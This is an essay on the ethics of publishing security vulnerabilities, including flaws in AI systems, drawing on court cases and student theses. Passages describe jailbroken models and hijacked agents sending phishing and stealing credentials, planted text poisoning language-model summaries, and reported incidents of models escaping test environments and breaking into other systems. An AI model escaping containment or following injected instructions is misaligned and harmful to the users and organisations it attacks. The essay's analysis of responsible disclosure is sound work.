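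Researchers who publish on AI vulnerabilities can easily foresee misuse in general. Souly and colleagues, for example, acknowledged in print that their poisoning study might encourage attackers. Harm to a particular intelligence agency is much harder to foresee, because researchers usually don't know which models the agency runs. A fair standard is to judge them by what they could have found out with modest effort, such as whether a public contract names the model. By that standard, failing to think about misuse is a poor excuse, though it may be a common one. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that security papers often treat ethics inadequately because their authors do not realise that the work raises ethical questions.

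Foresight also matters more here than the outcome. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, imagine researchers who scan the internet knowing that the scan could crash some machines. In one version it shuts down insulin pumps in hospitals, and in another nothing crashes. The researchers made the same decision both times, but judging it by the actual result would blame them only in the first version, whereas judging it by the likely result would treat both versions alike. In intelligence work the actual result usually stays secret, so the likely result is the only workable basis for judgement.

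### The attacker's free choice

A paper contributes to an attack only if it gives the attacker some uplift, and an author can rarely prove that it gave none.

Researchers often reply that the attacker's free choice breaks the chain of causation between the paper and the harm. Courts sometimes reason this way. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, held that a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for someone else was not guilty of manslaughter, because the other man had freely chosen to inject it. But in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), a civil case, the same court held that the government could be liable for a yacht that young offenders damaged while escaping from an island. The offenders had also acted freely, but the guards who were supposed to control them had gone to bed. Authors have no such control over their readers, so the legal analogy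 mostly favours them.

Moral responsibility extends further than legal liability. Like a researcher, an arms manufacturer can say that it neither intended the misuse nor was directly responsible for it. Douglas thinks this may somewhat weaken the manufacturer's duty to consider how buyers will use its products, but does not remove it. The same seems true of a researcher, whose duty is weaker still if the paper has much better uses than a weapon does.

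The reply would also deny authors credit for the good their papers do, since a defender who reads a paper and repairs a system makes a free choice too. Authors who relied on this reply could not then defend publication by pointing to the repairs it leads to. *The past and future of RRI*, an article on responsible research and innovation, quotes an aphorism by Jerome Ravetz about this kind of selective accounting: "Scientists take credit for penicillin, but Society takes the blame for the Bomb".

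A better defence relies on the difference between intending harm and merely foreseeing it. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, explains the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, a person may do something with a foreseen bad effect if four conditions hold:

- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person does not intend the bad effect.
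- The good effect does not come about through the bad one.
- The good effect outweighs the bad one.

Most vulnerability papers easily meet the first two conditions. An author who hopes that a few real attacks will shame a vendor into action fails the third, because the harm would then be the means of getting the repair. The doctrine gives other honest authors some protection from blame, but it still requires them to weigh what defenders gain against what attackers gain.

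### Whether a safer way existed

Whether the author had a safer way to publish probably decides more cases than the other two premises. When a commercial vendor accepts reports and can repair the flaw, a private warning is a small burden on the author, and skipping it is hard to defend. If attackers then exploit the flaw before the vendor can repair it, the author is partly responsible for their head start.

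The premise may fail when leaving out details or delaying publication would achieve little, so that not publishing is the only safer option. The author would then lose a publication, and defenders may miss a warning. Whether those losses are reasonable depends on how likely and how serious the misuse is.

A researcher who takes reasonable precautions when publishing may still help someone do harm. The researcher then has reason to regret the harm and perhaps to help repair it, but does not deserve much blame. Otherwise, anyone who published a true and useful result about security would be at fault whenever a criminal used it.

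### The implant that nobody can repair

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about what to do. Kohno and colleagues designed the case of the medical implant whose maker went bankrupt to show how this happens. Kohno had faced a related problem himself when he co-authored a 2008 study that found flaws in a real implant.

*Computer Security Research, Moral Dilemmas, and Ethical Frameworks* (2023), a shorter article by the same three authors, describes a hypothetical case in which about 85,000 people in the United States have an implant with a security flaw. The implant extends life by ten years on average, and doctors are still implanting the remaining stock. Nobody can update the software, but the case assumes that nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if it becomes public. Other researchers would learn nothing from it. If the researchers told all the relevant doctors, everyone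 would eventually find out, so they must either tell the public or tell no one.

A consequentialist judges a decision by its results, and so would make no announcement. After an announcement, some patients would have the device removed and die sooner, and others would keep it and live in fear of an attack that will never come. If 1% of the American patients lost ten years each, the total would be 850 × 10 = 8,500 years of life. The announcement would make no one safer, because the risk of attack was already zero. Most patients would also prefer not to know.

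In duty-based (deontological) ethics, the choice depends on what the researchers owe each patient. Patients have a right to make informed decisions about their own bodies, and the researchers would be making that decision for them by hiding the flaw. On this view, the researchers must disclose it, even if most patients would rather not have known. Kohno and colleagues put the choice to readers in an informal poll, and opinions were split.

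The two approaches lead to different decisions when the risk of attack is assumed to be zero. Kohno and colleagues explain that if the risk were real, a consequentialist would compare the expected harm with and without disclosure. Someone who reasons from duties would also have to consider the rights of patients whose devices attackers compromise because of the announcement. Either approach could then support disclosing or not disclosing. Kohno and colleagues don't recommend one approach over the other, but they warn researchers not to decide first and then pick whichever approach supports their decision.

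### A parallel case in an intelligence agency

Suppose a small company sold an image classifier to an intelligence agency and then went bankrupt. Researchers studying a public copy find a way to make it miss military vehicles. Retraining does not fix the flaw, and the agency will need two years to replace the software. The researchers know from an old procurement notice that the agency bought the classifier.

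The two approaches again seem to diverge. A consequentialist would worry that an adversary will hide its vehicles and the agency will miss preparations for an attack. Someone who reasons from duties might say that citizens have a right to know if their government relies on faulty software to make decisions about war. But the two cases differ in several ways, and the differences mostly make the researchers' choice easier.

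States look for ways to deceive each other's sensors, so there is some risk of exploitation. This strengthens the case against immediate publication under both approaches, because the people an undetected attack would kill also have rights.

The researchers' third option is to warn the agency or an official response team privately and publish later. In the implant case a private warning is useless, because it would leak and the patients could do nothing safe with it. An agency is much better at keeping secrets than the medical profession, and it can protect itself without a repair by having people check the images or by using a second sensor.

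The patients who have a right to know about the implant also bear its risk, but with the classifier these are different people. Citizens may have a right to know, while soldiers may bear the risk of a missed attack and people abroad may die if the software misidentifies a bus as a launcher. None of them can have the classifier removed, as a patient can with an implant. Disclosure lets citizens debate the issue in an election, which is valuable but slower and less certain than deciding about one's own body.

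Kohno and colleagues suggest that in reality the researchers might hand the decision to the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. Intelligence agencies also have overseers, including inspectors general and legislative committees, but they do not normally assess academic manuscripts. They also answer to the same state as the agency. A foreign researcher may have no reason to trust them and may not want the agency to succeed.

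### Ten groups with the same finding

If several groups hold the same finding, any one of them can release it, even if the rest think publication would be a mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this makes harmful releases too likely even when everyone means well.

Let *N* be the number of groups and *p* the chance that any one of them wrongly judges a harmful publication to be beneficial. If the groups make their judgements independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

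*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If ten groups each have a 10% chance of error, the probability *P* that the harmful paper comes out is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues get a similar result from a model in which each agent estimates the value of an action with a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one does is roughly half.

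One of their examples is the *Progressive* article on the hydrogen bomb, though they leave open whether publishing it was a mistake. Only four governments were thought to know how the bomb worked, and each had kept it secret, but the magazine judged that publication was in the public interest.

Their remedy is a principle of conformity, which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can discuss the decision together, defer to others, or each demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, a single agent should proceed whenever its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should proceed only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

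The obvious objection is that the same arithmetic can justify too much silence. If every group needs the consent of all the others, one overcautious group can block a paper that would have protected people. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call spoiling, and say that it has the same form with the sign reversed. With ten groups and a 10% chance of error each, the possible rules compare as follows:

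| Rule for publishing | Chance that a harmful paper comes out | Chance that a beneficial paper does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may decide | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| All ten must agree | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| At least six must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |

A majority vote is far better than either extreme in this example, but the example assumes that the groups know about each other and that their errors are independent. Researchers who attend the same conferences and need publications for the same kinds of job probably make the same mistakes. If all ten groups always erred together, a vote would be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single group.

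A group also has to guess how many others have made the same finding. If it overestimates the number, it may withhold a useful paper for no reason. If many others do have the finding, an adversary has probably discovered the weakness too, so publication may do less harm than the group fears. The curse is therefore most worrying when several careful groups have a finding that hostile intelligence services lack. This can happen, for example when the work needs a rare kind of computer, but it is unusual.

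An author can get some of the benefit of a vote by consulting two or three people who don't stand to gain from the paper. A coordination centre such as CERT/CC may be even more useful, since it may know whether others have reported the same flaw. If most of those consulted advise waiting, the author should need a strong reason to go ahead, but a single objection should not be enough to stop publication.

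### Whose security counts

Calling a publication harmful assumes a view about whom it harms. A method for hiding vehicles from an image classifier could help an aggressor conceal an invasion or help a small country protect its army from one.

Academics owe something to the society that supports and protects them, but they also have duties to their students, to other researchers and to the users of the models they study, who may live in other countries. A laboratory in Europe may have American funding and students from a dozen countries, and people everywhere may use the model it studies. A rule that researchers must always protect their own government's systems would also require Chinese researchers to help conceal weaknesses in Chinese surveillance software, which few American policymakers would want.

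States also publish flaws in their rivals' systems. On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones. In tests with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were also on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

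The evaluation gave people good reason to be careful with DeepSeek's models. Attackers learned little about method from it because the jailbreaking technique was already common, but they did learn that these models were easier targets. The evaluators were also not neutral. They worked for the Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the announcement to warn that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Such interests affect which comparisons a government chooses to publish, but they do not make the figures wrong, and others can check them by downloading and testing the models.

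The episode weakens any claim that publishing weaknesses in a state's AI is irresponsible in itself. A government that publishes the failure rates of a rival's models can hardly object in principle when a foreign university does the same to that government's models, though it can still object to particular details. Authors can test their decision by asking whether they would accept the same publication, with the same notice and omissions, if the system belonged to their own side.

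The public also has an interest in knowing when its government's AI is unreliable. People pay for these systems, some come under suspicion because of them, and all live with the consequences if a false report leads to a war, as one nearly did with the Chinese ship. Agencies have little incentive to announce such failures.

The public interest is mostly in knowing how often a system fails and how much officials rely on it, rather than how to make it fail. Citizens learn a great deal from a finding that a type of model invents facts in one summary out of twenty, and an adversary can do little with it. A paint pattern that hides a vehicle is useful to an adversary but teaches citizens little. The two kinds of information cannot always be separated, since an adversary could also use a table showing that a classifier misses most vehicles in snow to decide when to move. In such a case, the researcher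 could publish the overall error rate and give the breakdown only to the operator. Where the two can be separated, keeping failure rates secret mainly protects officials from embarrassment, which researchers have no duty to do.

### Who owes what

Authors make the final decision to publish, but they often know the least about the consequences. Other people and institutions know or control things that authors do not, so responsibility for misuse should be divided accordingly.

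| Who | What they know or control | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The details of the finding | A serious assessment of misuse, a warning to those who can act, and a considered choice of what to release |
| Supervisor | Experience, contacts and influence over the student's career | Early advice, and protection for a student who waits |
| University | Lawyers, ethics boards and employment | A quick route to expert advice, and support if a vendor threatens to sue |
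| Venue | Reviewers and the date of publication | Rules that reward disclosure, and a way to delay a paper |
| Funder | Money and contract terms | Funds for the extra work, and no hidden veto |
| State | Which systems its agencies use | A safe way to report, and prompt repairs |

A supervisor often has more at stake in a student's result than an independent adviser, and much less to lose from a delay than the student. In one case from Kohno and colleagues, a vendor might sue over the last piece of a doctoral student's dissertation. A lawsuit could prevent the student from graduating and starting a job, while the supervisor would still have a job. In its 2026 ethics guidelines, USENIX, the association that runs a major computer security conference, tells research teams to make clear that their most junior members could make the decisions that were right for them.

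Universities mostly rely on ethics boards that protect the people who take part in experiments. A paper on fooling a classifier may have no participants, so a board could approve it without considering who might misuse it. Boards also miss problems closer to their usual work. Kohno and colleagues describe researchers who submitted deliberately flawed code to open-source projects to see whether anyone would notice. Neither the researchers nor their board had recognised this as an experiment on people, and the researchers later withdrew their paper. USENIX therefore does not accept a board's approval as a substitute for the authors' own analysis.

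For 2026, USENIX required every submission to its security conference to include an appendix on ethics. Authors had to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, describe the possible harms and explain why they went ahead. The 2026 guidelines also say that the most ethical course is sometimes not to publish, or not to do the research. In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX made the appendix optional but strongly encourages one and refers authors to the 2026 guidelines. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper, and the conference can reject one on ethical grounds.

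Under its 2026 guidelines, USENIX expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it unless they have strong reasons for a different timetable, and it may reject a paper if they submit it without doing so. If the flaw affects many organisations, they can report it through a coordinating body. The 2027 rules also allow authors to keep code from the public because of the risk of attack, and to ask for an embargo until the conference opens. A paper submitted on 25 August 2026 could stay out of the proceedings until 11 August 2027, which is much longer than most software repairs take.

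Machine-learning conferences ask for less. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest, sends a paper to a separate ethics review mainly when someone raises a concern during the main review, and it bases acceptance on the main reviews alone. Under its code of ethics, authors who expose a vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. NeurIPS can reject work that violates the code and may revoke a paper's published status. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) recommends but does not require an ethics statement for 2027, though it requires authors to state how they used AI.

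The NeurIPS rule works badly for the systems that matter most here. An agency that uses a model secretly has no public disclosure procedure for authors to follow, and an author who obeyed the confidentiality terms of some jailbreak programmes could never submit the paper. USENIX has a better approach because it asks authors to justify their disclosure timetable and lets them use an intermediary. But neither conference can recall a preprint. Lent and colleagues also found no paper in their survey that reported warning a vendor. Conferences could try to change this by asking about disclosure on the submission form.

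The state shares the duty to prevent misuse. Only the government knows whether an agency uses a vulnerable model, and only the agency can change how its analysts use it. A state has little ground to blame researchers for publishing if it gives them no safe way to report flaws, or keeps the flaws they report secret for use in its own attacks.

In October 2026 scientists asked for more openness from organisations that develop, deploy or test AI models with hacking abilities. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* followed several incidents in which models had escaped from poorly isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By 13 October the letter had 420 signatories, among them Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, and Dan Boneh, a cryptographer at Stanford. They made three recommendations:

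- Organisations should adopt much stronger containment at once, and at first disconnect such models from the internet by default.
- An international body should set standards for alignment and containment, and keep a record of failures.
- Organisations must report security incidents involving containment failures to that body, which should "eventually" become public.

The signatories were writing about incidents rather than research papers, so they did not say when an academic should publish an attack. But they propose a confidential report followed by publication, which resembles coordinated disclosure, and they place the duty on the organisation whose system failed. Their recommendations make no exception for intelligence agencies. An agency seems very unlikely to report an escaped model to an international body with members from rival states. It could report to its own legislature's oversight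 committee instead, which would provide some accountability but leave other developers at risk of repeating the mistake.

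## Master's and doctoral theses with security-relevant findings

Students usually cannot put a worrying result aside and write about something else, as researchers with permanent jobs can. Examiners must read the thesis before the university awards the degree, and doctoral students must normally deposit a copy in the university library afterwards. A doctoral student may have spent four years on the work. A master's student may have only a few months, hardly longer than the roughly 100 days vendors typically take to repair one flaw.

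Students are also the least experienced people involved, and they depend on their supervisors for advice, references and often money. The university has more say over a thesis than over a conference paper because it sets the rules for examination and deposit, which differ by country and degree. In Germany, a master's thesis is easy to keep private because it normally stays in the university's files, but a doctoral candidate generally has to publish the thesis before using the title of doctor, which makes keeping it private very hard.

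Some theses contain security-relevant research, meaning results that someone could misuse to seriously harm people, the state or other protected interests. The best-known disputes over such work by students and their supervisors concern cables, bank cards and chips rather than AI, but students and supervisors would face much the same decisions with a thesis on deceiving an image classifier.

### Sean Gorman's map

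Sean Gorman began studying the physical layout of the internet as a master's student in 1997. He wanted to know who was connected, who was not, and how much this mattered to local economies. He moved to George Mason University in Virginia for his doctorate about a month before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and his research then turned to security. He worked with Laurie Schintler, his academic adviser, and Rajendra Kulkarni, a research instructor.

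Gorman's team mapped the country's fibre-optic cables and the businesses that relied on them. Blumenfeld (2003) reported in The Washington Post that Gorman could click on a bank in Manhattan and see which companies ran lines into it. None of the material was classified. News reports described all of it as free on the internet, but George Mason University (2003) said that the team had also bought data from firms. Each cable was already on some public or commercial record, so the map was sensitive because it combined those records, which is known as the mosaic effect.

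Starting in May 2002, the university's Critical Infrastructure Protection Project, which sponsored the work, arranged for Gorman and Schintler to show it to officials and executives. John McCarthy, who ran the project, recalled that the officials wanted to "scarf this up and classify it". At a meeting of chief information officers from large financial companies, executives suggested that the two researchers should not leave the building with their laptop. Richard Clarke, who had recently left his post as the White House's cyberterrorism chief, told Blumenfeld that Gorman should hand in the dissertation and get his grade, and that he and his professor should then burn it.

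Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told WNYC Studios that the officials had no power to classify privately produced work. But the government could still offer money. Brenton Greene of the Department of Homeland Security called the project "a cookbook", recommended against distributing it openly and was trying to help the university's centre get federal funding. Kathleen Sullivan, then dean of Stanford Law School, told Blumenfeld that the government uses research funding to persuade people not to say things it could not constitutionally forbid.

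The university decided that Gorman would publish only the most general parts of his work. It also set security rules for the laboratory, which had an electronic lock and admitted only the three researchers. They took out their own rubbish, and when a computer failed they froze its hard drive, smashed it and ran magnets over it. The Washington Post agreed, at the university's insistence, not to print the results. Gorman worried that he would be hard to hire as an academic if he could not discuss his specialty.

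Gorman later said the meetings quickly resolved his concerns about the degree. According to Schintler, they produced guidelines on what was sensitive and what the researchers could publish. She also said the researchers cared more about their mathematical models of how networks behave than about the cables, and could have tested the models on motorways or air traffic control instead. This probably made the compromise possible, because Gorman could leave out the detailed map without removing his contribution to the field.

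Gorman assured the Department of Homeland Security that he could publish the dissertation and put the more sensitive information in a separate report (Rappaport, *On the Map*). He received his doctorate in 2004. In September 2005 he told a mailing list for network operators that a slightly expanded version was out as a book and was "sure to be anti-climactic" (Gorman 2005, *GMU Dissertation*). The publisher's description of the book, *Networks, Security and Complexity*, mentions methods for identifying a network's critical parts and for spending a limited budget on protecting them, as well as case studies of past failures. In 2006 Gorman founded a mapping company with two of the school's professors, and Homeland Security became one of its main clients.

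The account of this good outcome comes mostly from the university, which wanted a good relationship with the department, but the degree and the book are matters of record. It is less clear whether the restrictions prevented any harm. Aftergood doubted that a terrorist would need a doctoral dissertation to find a vulnerable target. Gorman told Fox News that a real playbook for terrorists should probably be burned, but that his dissertation was not one (*Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much*).

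The private briefings helped defenders. After seeing how much their systems depended on one another, the financial companies planned an exercise with the telecommunications industry to simulate a combined bomb and cyber attack. Michael Vatis, the first director of the National Infrastructure Protection Center, was wary of the time between exposing a weakness and repairing it, although he did not think obscurity was a winning strategy. The briefings shortened that time for the companies that could act, without revealing the weak points to everyone else.

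An AI thesis can follow Gorman's example if its attack on a particular system only illustrates a general result. Doing so is much harder if the attack is the whole contribution, because the examiners would have little left to assess.

### Omar Choudary's card reader

In 2010 Omar Choudary, a master's student at the University of Cambridge, put his thesis online. It described a hand-held device that intercepts the messages between a bank card and a payment terminal. The device could be used to test for a flaw that let someone pay with a card without knowing its PIN. Cambridge researchers Steven Murdoch, Saar Drimer and Ross Anderson found the flaw in 2009, reported it to the banking industry and published it in February 2010.

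That December, Melanie Johnson, chair of the UK Cards Association, the industry's trade body, complained to the university. According to iTnews' *Bank lobby warns Cambridge over IT security thesis*, she wrote that the thesis went beyond responsible disclosure and worried that the university might publish more damaging research in the same detail. Fearn (2011), in *Scholars chip in with a defence of freedom*, reports that she feared it could encourage "nuisance attacks" or give organised criminals something to develop further.

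The university passed the letter to Anderson, who refused to remove the thesis. In his reply, *Responsible disclosure and academic freedom* (Anderson, 2010), he pointed out that Choudary had published the thesis himself, so the association should have asked him. The thesis was lawful and already public. It contained no new information about the flaw, and Choudary had left out the attack code, which the three researchers had released with their own paper. Anderson added that the university would have to support a student's decision to publish even if it disagreed with the material. He then responded to Johnson's complaint by having the thesis issued as a Computer Laboratory technical report, which made it permanent, easier to cite and more widely available.

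Anderson had a stake in the dispute, since he had helped discover the flaw and the complaint also concerned his own web page. But his main reasons are sound. The paper and the code had been public for months, so the thesis gave attackers little new help in exploiting the flaw. Johnson's objection to the device was stronger, because a working design saves engineering time. Anderson answered that the device's main uses were defensive. Customers could use it to monitor their payments, and shops and banks could use it to check their suppliers' claims about security.

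The association had said that the attack no longer worked. A year later, Anderson (2011) wrote in *Responsible disclosure and academic freedom* that Barclays had introduced a partial fix, but that his group had since found the flaw working again with a Barclays card in a Barclays terminal. He said the BBC had filmed a card being used this way. His group would therefore stop reporting flaws to the association and would go to the European Central Bank, effective national regulators and people it trusted inside the banks. The association had tried to suppress a student's thesis, and as a result it lost early warnings from one of the leading groups in its field.

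### The Mifare and Megamos rulings

Two disputes involving Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, went to court, and the courts decided them differently. The first concerned the Mifare Classic, a chip made by NXP. The Dutch public transport card and access passes for government buildings used it, according to Computable's *Krakers ov-chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008). In March 2008 researchers led by Bart Jacobs demonstrated that the chip was insecure. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) says that it told the government and NXP at once, in confidence, and withheld the details to give them time to act. It sent NXP the article in June and planned to publish it at a conference in October.

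In early July, NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop publication. The judge temporarily barred the researchers from speaking about their findings, then ruled for them on 18 July. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* reports that the judge found a ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows restrictions only when a pressing social need is convincingly demonstrated. He also found that the university had acted with due care, and that the public had a strong interest in learning about the chip's defects so that people could protect themselves. He attributed any damage to the production of a defective chip rather than to the article.

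The last reason is the weakest. NXP was responsible for the flaw, but publication could still lead to attacks that would not have happened otherwise, and NXP said some customers would need years to change their systems. The judge's point about precautions is more convincing, because a government office that knows its passes are insecure can post a guard at the door the same day. Another researcher, Karsten Nohl, had also worked on breaking the chip's algorithm the year before, so NXP could not have kept the weakness secret by stopping Radboud from publishing.

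The second dispute concerned Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that lets the engine start. Roel Verdult and Baris Ege, doctoral students at Radboud, and Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham found weaknesses in it and told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012. They planned to publish in August 2013 at the USENIX security conference. Volkswagen, which used the chip, learned of the paper only in May 2013 and sued in London. The paper included the chip's secret algorithm, which belonged to the technology company Thales. The researchers had worked it out from a €1,000 program that a Bulgarian company sold for making car keys.

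The High Court sided with Volkswagen in June 2013. *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), a lawyer's summary of the judgment, explains that the parties argued the case on the assumption that people may lawfully take apart a product they have bought to learn its secrets. But Mr Justice Birss thought the Bulgarian program had "murky" origins and the researchers had done little to find out whether its makers had obtained the algorithm legitimately. Volkswagen and Thales would therefore probably show at trial that publication was a breach of confidence.

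The judge then weighed freedom of expression against the risk of car theft. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* quotes him as recognising the value of academic free speech but also citing "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". He ordered the researchers to remove the sensitive material rather than ban the whole paper.

The researchers withdrew the paper and posted a cryptographic hash of it to claim priority (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, 2013). USENIX supported them publicly, and Verdult gave a conference talk that left out the technical core. The paper appeared in August 2015, after the injunction was lifted. According to Help Net Security's *Security flaws could allow attackers to steal over 100 different cars* (2015), the published version omitted one sentence that could have helped attackers without technical skills.

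The two-year delay lasted half as long as a typical Dutch doctorate and ended with the removal of a single sentence. This suggests that the order restricted more than it needed to, although the industry may have used the time to address the attacks. In a passage quoted by SOLV (2015), the paper reported that the researchers understood there were now measures against two of the attacks, which depended on badly configured chips. Anderson complained at the time that the order would not stop criminals and would keep honest people from learning about the problem.

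Both rulings were preliminary, so neither court fully tested the evidence. For students, the most useful difference between them is where the information came from. The reasoning in the Volkswagen case poses little risk to a student who downloads a public model under its licence. A student who studies leaked weights, or a contractor's tool of unknown origin, could face the same claim of breach of confidence. Before starting, that student should record where the material came from and ask the university's lawyers about it.

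The Megamos researchers also gave nine months' notice, but they gave it to the chip's manufacturer, and Volkswagen did not learn of the flaw until about six months later. The developer of a language model may similarly fail to warn a contractor that has built the model into an intelligence system. A student can reduce this risk by asking the developer in writing to pass the warning and the publication date on to its customers.

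### Ways to restrict a thesis

A university that wants to protect part of a thesis has several options, and some government institutions have others.

| Instrument | Who can read the sensitive part | When others can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo on the whole thesis | Examiners and a few staff | On a fixed date, unless the university extends it |
| Restricted annex that the library keeps closed | Examiners and approved readers | When the university decides to open it |
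| Public thesis with an appendix that the author does not deposit | Whoever the author or another keeper chooses | Perhaps never |
| Distribution statement | The officials or contractors it names | When the responsible office changes it |
| Classification | People with a clearance and a need to know | When an official declassifies it |

An embargo works best when a vendor has promised a fix by a particular date. The library catalogue usually shows the title and abstract throughout the embargo, so the author has to word them carefully. In Britain, anyone can request an embargoed thesis under the Freedom of Information Act, and the university can refuse only if a legal exemption applies.

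A restricted annex is part of the thesis, so the examiners read it and it counts towards the degree. An appendix kept outside the library does not have to count, and Gorman's separate report was close to this. The author can choose between them by asking whether the thesis would pass without the sensitive material. If it would not, the examiners need to see the material, and the university should keep a copy in case anyone later questions the degree. Otherwise, there may be no reason for the library to store a dangerous file.

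The Naval Postgraduate School in California, which mainly teaches military officers, puts a distribution statement on each thesis. Statement A allows public release. Statements B to F limit readers to groups such as government agencies, their contractors or the defence department alone. The Pentagon's rules require a reason for each limit, and accepted reasons include that a document reveals vulnerabilities. The school can therefore share a thesis with the people who could fix a flaw without publishing or classifying the thesis. Restricted release is easier for naval officers, whose next job rarely depends on citations, than for students who want to become professors.

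The National Intelligence University, which the US government said in 2025 it would fold into the National Defense University, has let its students write classified theses. The students are American government and military staff with clearances, so they may be able to study a weakness in the system an agency actually uses, which outside academics cannot do. But outside academics also cannot check the results, and a hospital that runs the same commercial model does not learn about the weakness from the thesis.

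Many civilian universities accept no secret theses. Stanford, for example, has long barred research programmes that require secrecy. The usual reason is that a degree certifies a contribution to knowledge, which other people must be able to examine. The rule also protects students if a sponsor asks for secrecy halfway through, because a supervisor cannot be pressured into agreeing to what the university forbids. But a student with a dangerous result may have to leave it out or wait until the vulnerability is fixed. For most theses on AI vulnerabilities at an open university, the best compromise seems to be a public text with a short restricted annex and a date for reviewing the restriction.

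### Who reviews the risk

The university's ethics board is often the wrong body to decide which pages belong in the annex, because it mainly considers harm to participants. Under US federal rules, boards should not even count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the risks they assess. A board that approves a study of text that misleads language models may therefore have followed the rules by ignoring the possibility that a foreign intelligence service will use the findings.

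The boards played little visible part in the disputes above. George Mason's guidelines came out of meetings with officials and companies. Anderson did not think Choudary's experiment in a shop needed review by Cambridge's ethics committee, because the cardholder had consented and the merchant was paid. Even if he was right, his reasons addressed only harm to the participants.

British universities have separate guidance on security-sensitive research, which Universities UK, their representative body, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2019. It is largely meant to protect researchers from suspicion. In 2008, police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student at the University of Nottingham, over an al-Qaeda manual he was using for his research, and released him without charge. The guidance advises universities to register security-sensitive projects and store sensitive material on secure servers.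 It mainly covers research on terrorism and extremism, work commissioned by the military or under EU security programmes, and work that requires security clearance. A student who attacks a public language model without military funding may fall outside these categories.

Germany's system fits AI vulnerabilities better. In 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of basic research, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, recommended that research institutions set up committees for the ethics of security-relevant research, and many have. The committees consider what third parties could do with the results of research in any discipline, and can suggest changes to a project or its publication. They concentrate on results that someone could misuse directly. A tested method with code would probably qualify, but a general theorem about poisoning might not. The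 researchers normally decide whether to follow the committee's advice.

| | Typical ethics board | UK guidance | German committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Harm to participants | Safe and lawful handling of sensitive material | Misuse of results by third parties |
| Likely to catch an AI attack with no participants | No | Only if the topic or funding fits | Yes, if someone asks the committee |

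All of them depend on a student or supervisor recognising the problem and asking for help. Committees can also be too slow for a master's thesis. A department could instead ask two people outside the supervisor's group, one who understands the attack and one who knows the deposit rules, to read the sensitive pages within a fortnight. Their advice would not be binding, so a nervous reviewer could not block a student's degree.

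### A thesis from proposal to deposit

The following example is invented. A Brazilian doctoral student at an American university wants to study language models that summarise open-source intelligence, meaning information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as news articles and social media posts. She suspects that someone could distort the models' summaries by planting text in those sources.

At the proposal stage, the student and her supervisor decide to use only public models and articles, and to run every test on a closed copy of the data so that no planted text reaches the real internet. The department approves the topic. The university's research office checks the funding contract and removes a clause allowing the sponsor to forbid publication, because it could have made the deemed export rules apply. The ethics board confirms that the study has no human participants, but this doesn't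 address misuse, so the supervisor also asks two colleagues to read any sensitive results.

The student has the models summarise 400 sets of articles. When she adds one planted text to each set, the summary's main conclusion is wrong in 120 cases (30%), compared with 12 (3%) without it. With a defence that accepts a claim only if two independent sources support it, the failures fall to 32 (8%). The student and supervisor decide not to post a preprint yet. The two colleagues agree that the general danger is well known, but that her way of writing the planted text is new and easy to copy.

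On 1 February the student and supervisor write to warn the developers of the models and a coordination centre, and tell them that they will publish on 1 August. They make this decision themselves after consulting the university's lawyers. They describe the public models and do not guess which agencies use them. The student's name comes first on the report so that she still gets the credit if there is a delay, and she also posts a hash of her draft.

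**A call from an official.** In March an intelligence official telephones the supervisor, asks for the thesis to be classified and offers a secret briefing. The university's lawyers reply that the agency has no power to classify it, and invite the agency to identify the passages of concern in writing within 30 days. The supervisor, an American, declines the briefing because it could include information that the student is not allowed to hear, and accepting could mean having to submit later writing for review. If the agency gives a specific reason that the two colleagues find convincing, the student can move a passage to the annex.

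When writing up, the student decides, with her supervisor's advice, what to put in the public thesis and what to keep in a restricted annex. The thesis contains the failure rates, the general kind of attack, the experimental design and the defence, while the planted texts and the program that generates them go in the annex. Readers can learn from the thesis how far to trust AI summaries, and developers can build the defence without applying for access to the annex. The university's export control officer checks the annex before it leaves the laboratory, because material that the author does not intend to publish may lose its exemption from export controls, which matters if an examiner lives abroad.

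The examiners read the whole thesis in May, including the annex, under an agreement not to pass it on. The public part of the defence uses a harmless example, and the chair of the examining committee closes the room for questions about the annex. The examiners have no reason to mark the student down for restricting the annex, since they have seen everything in it.

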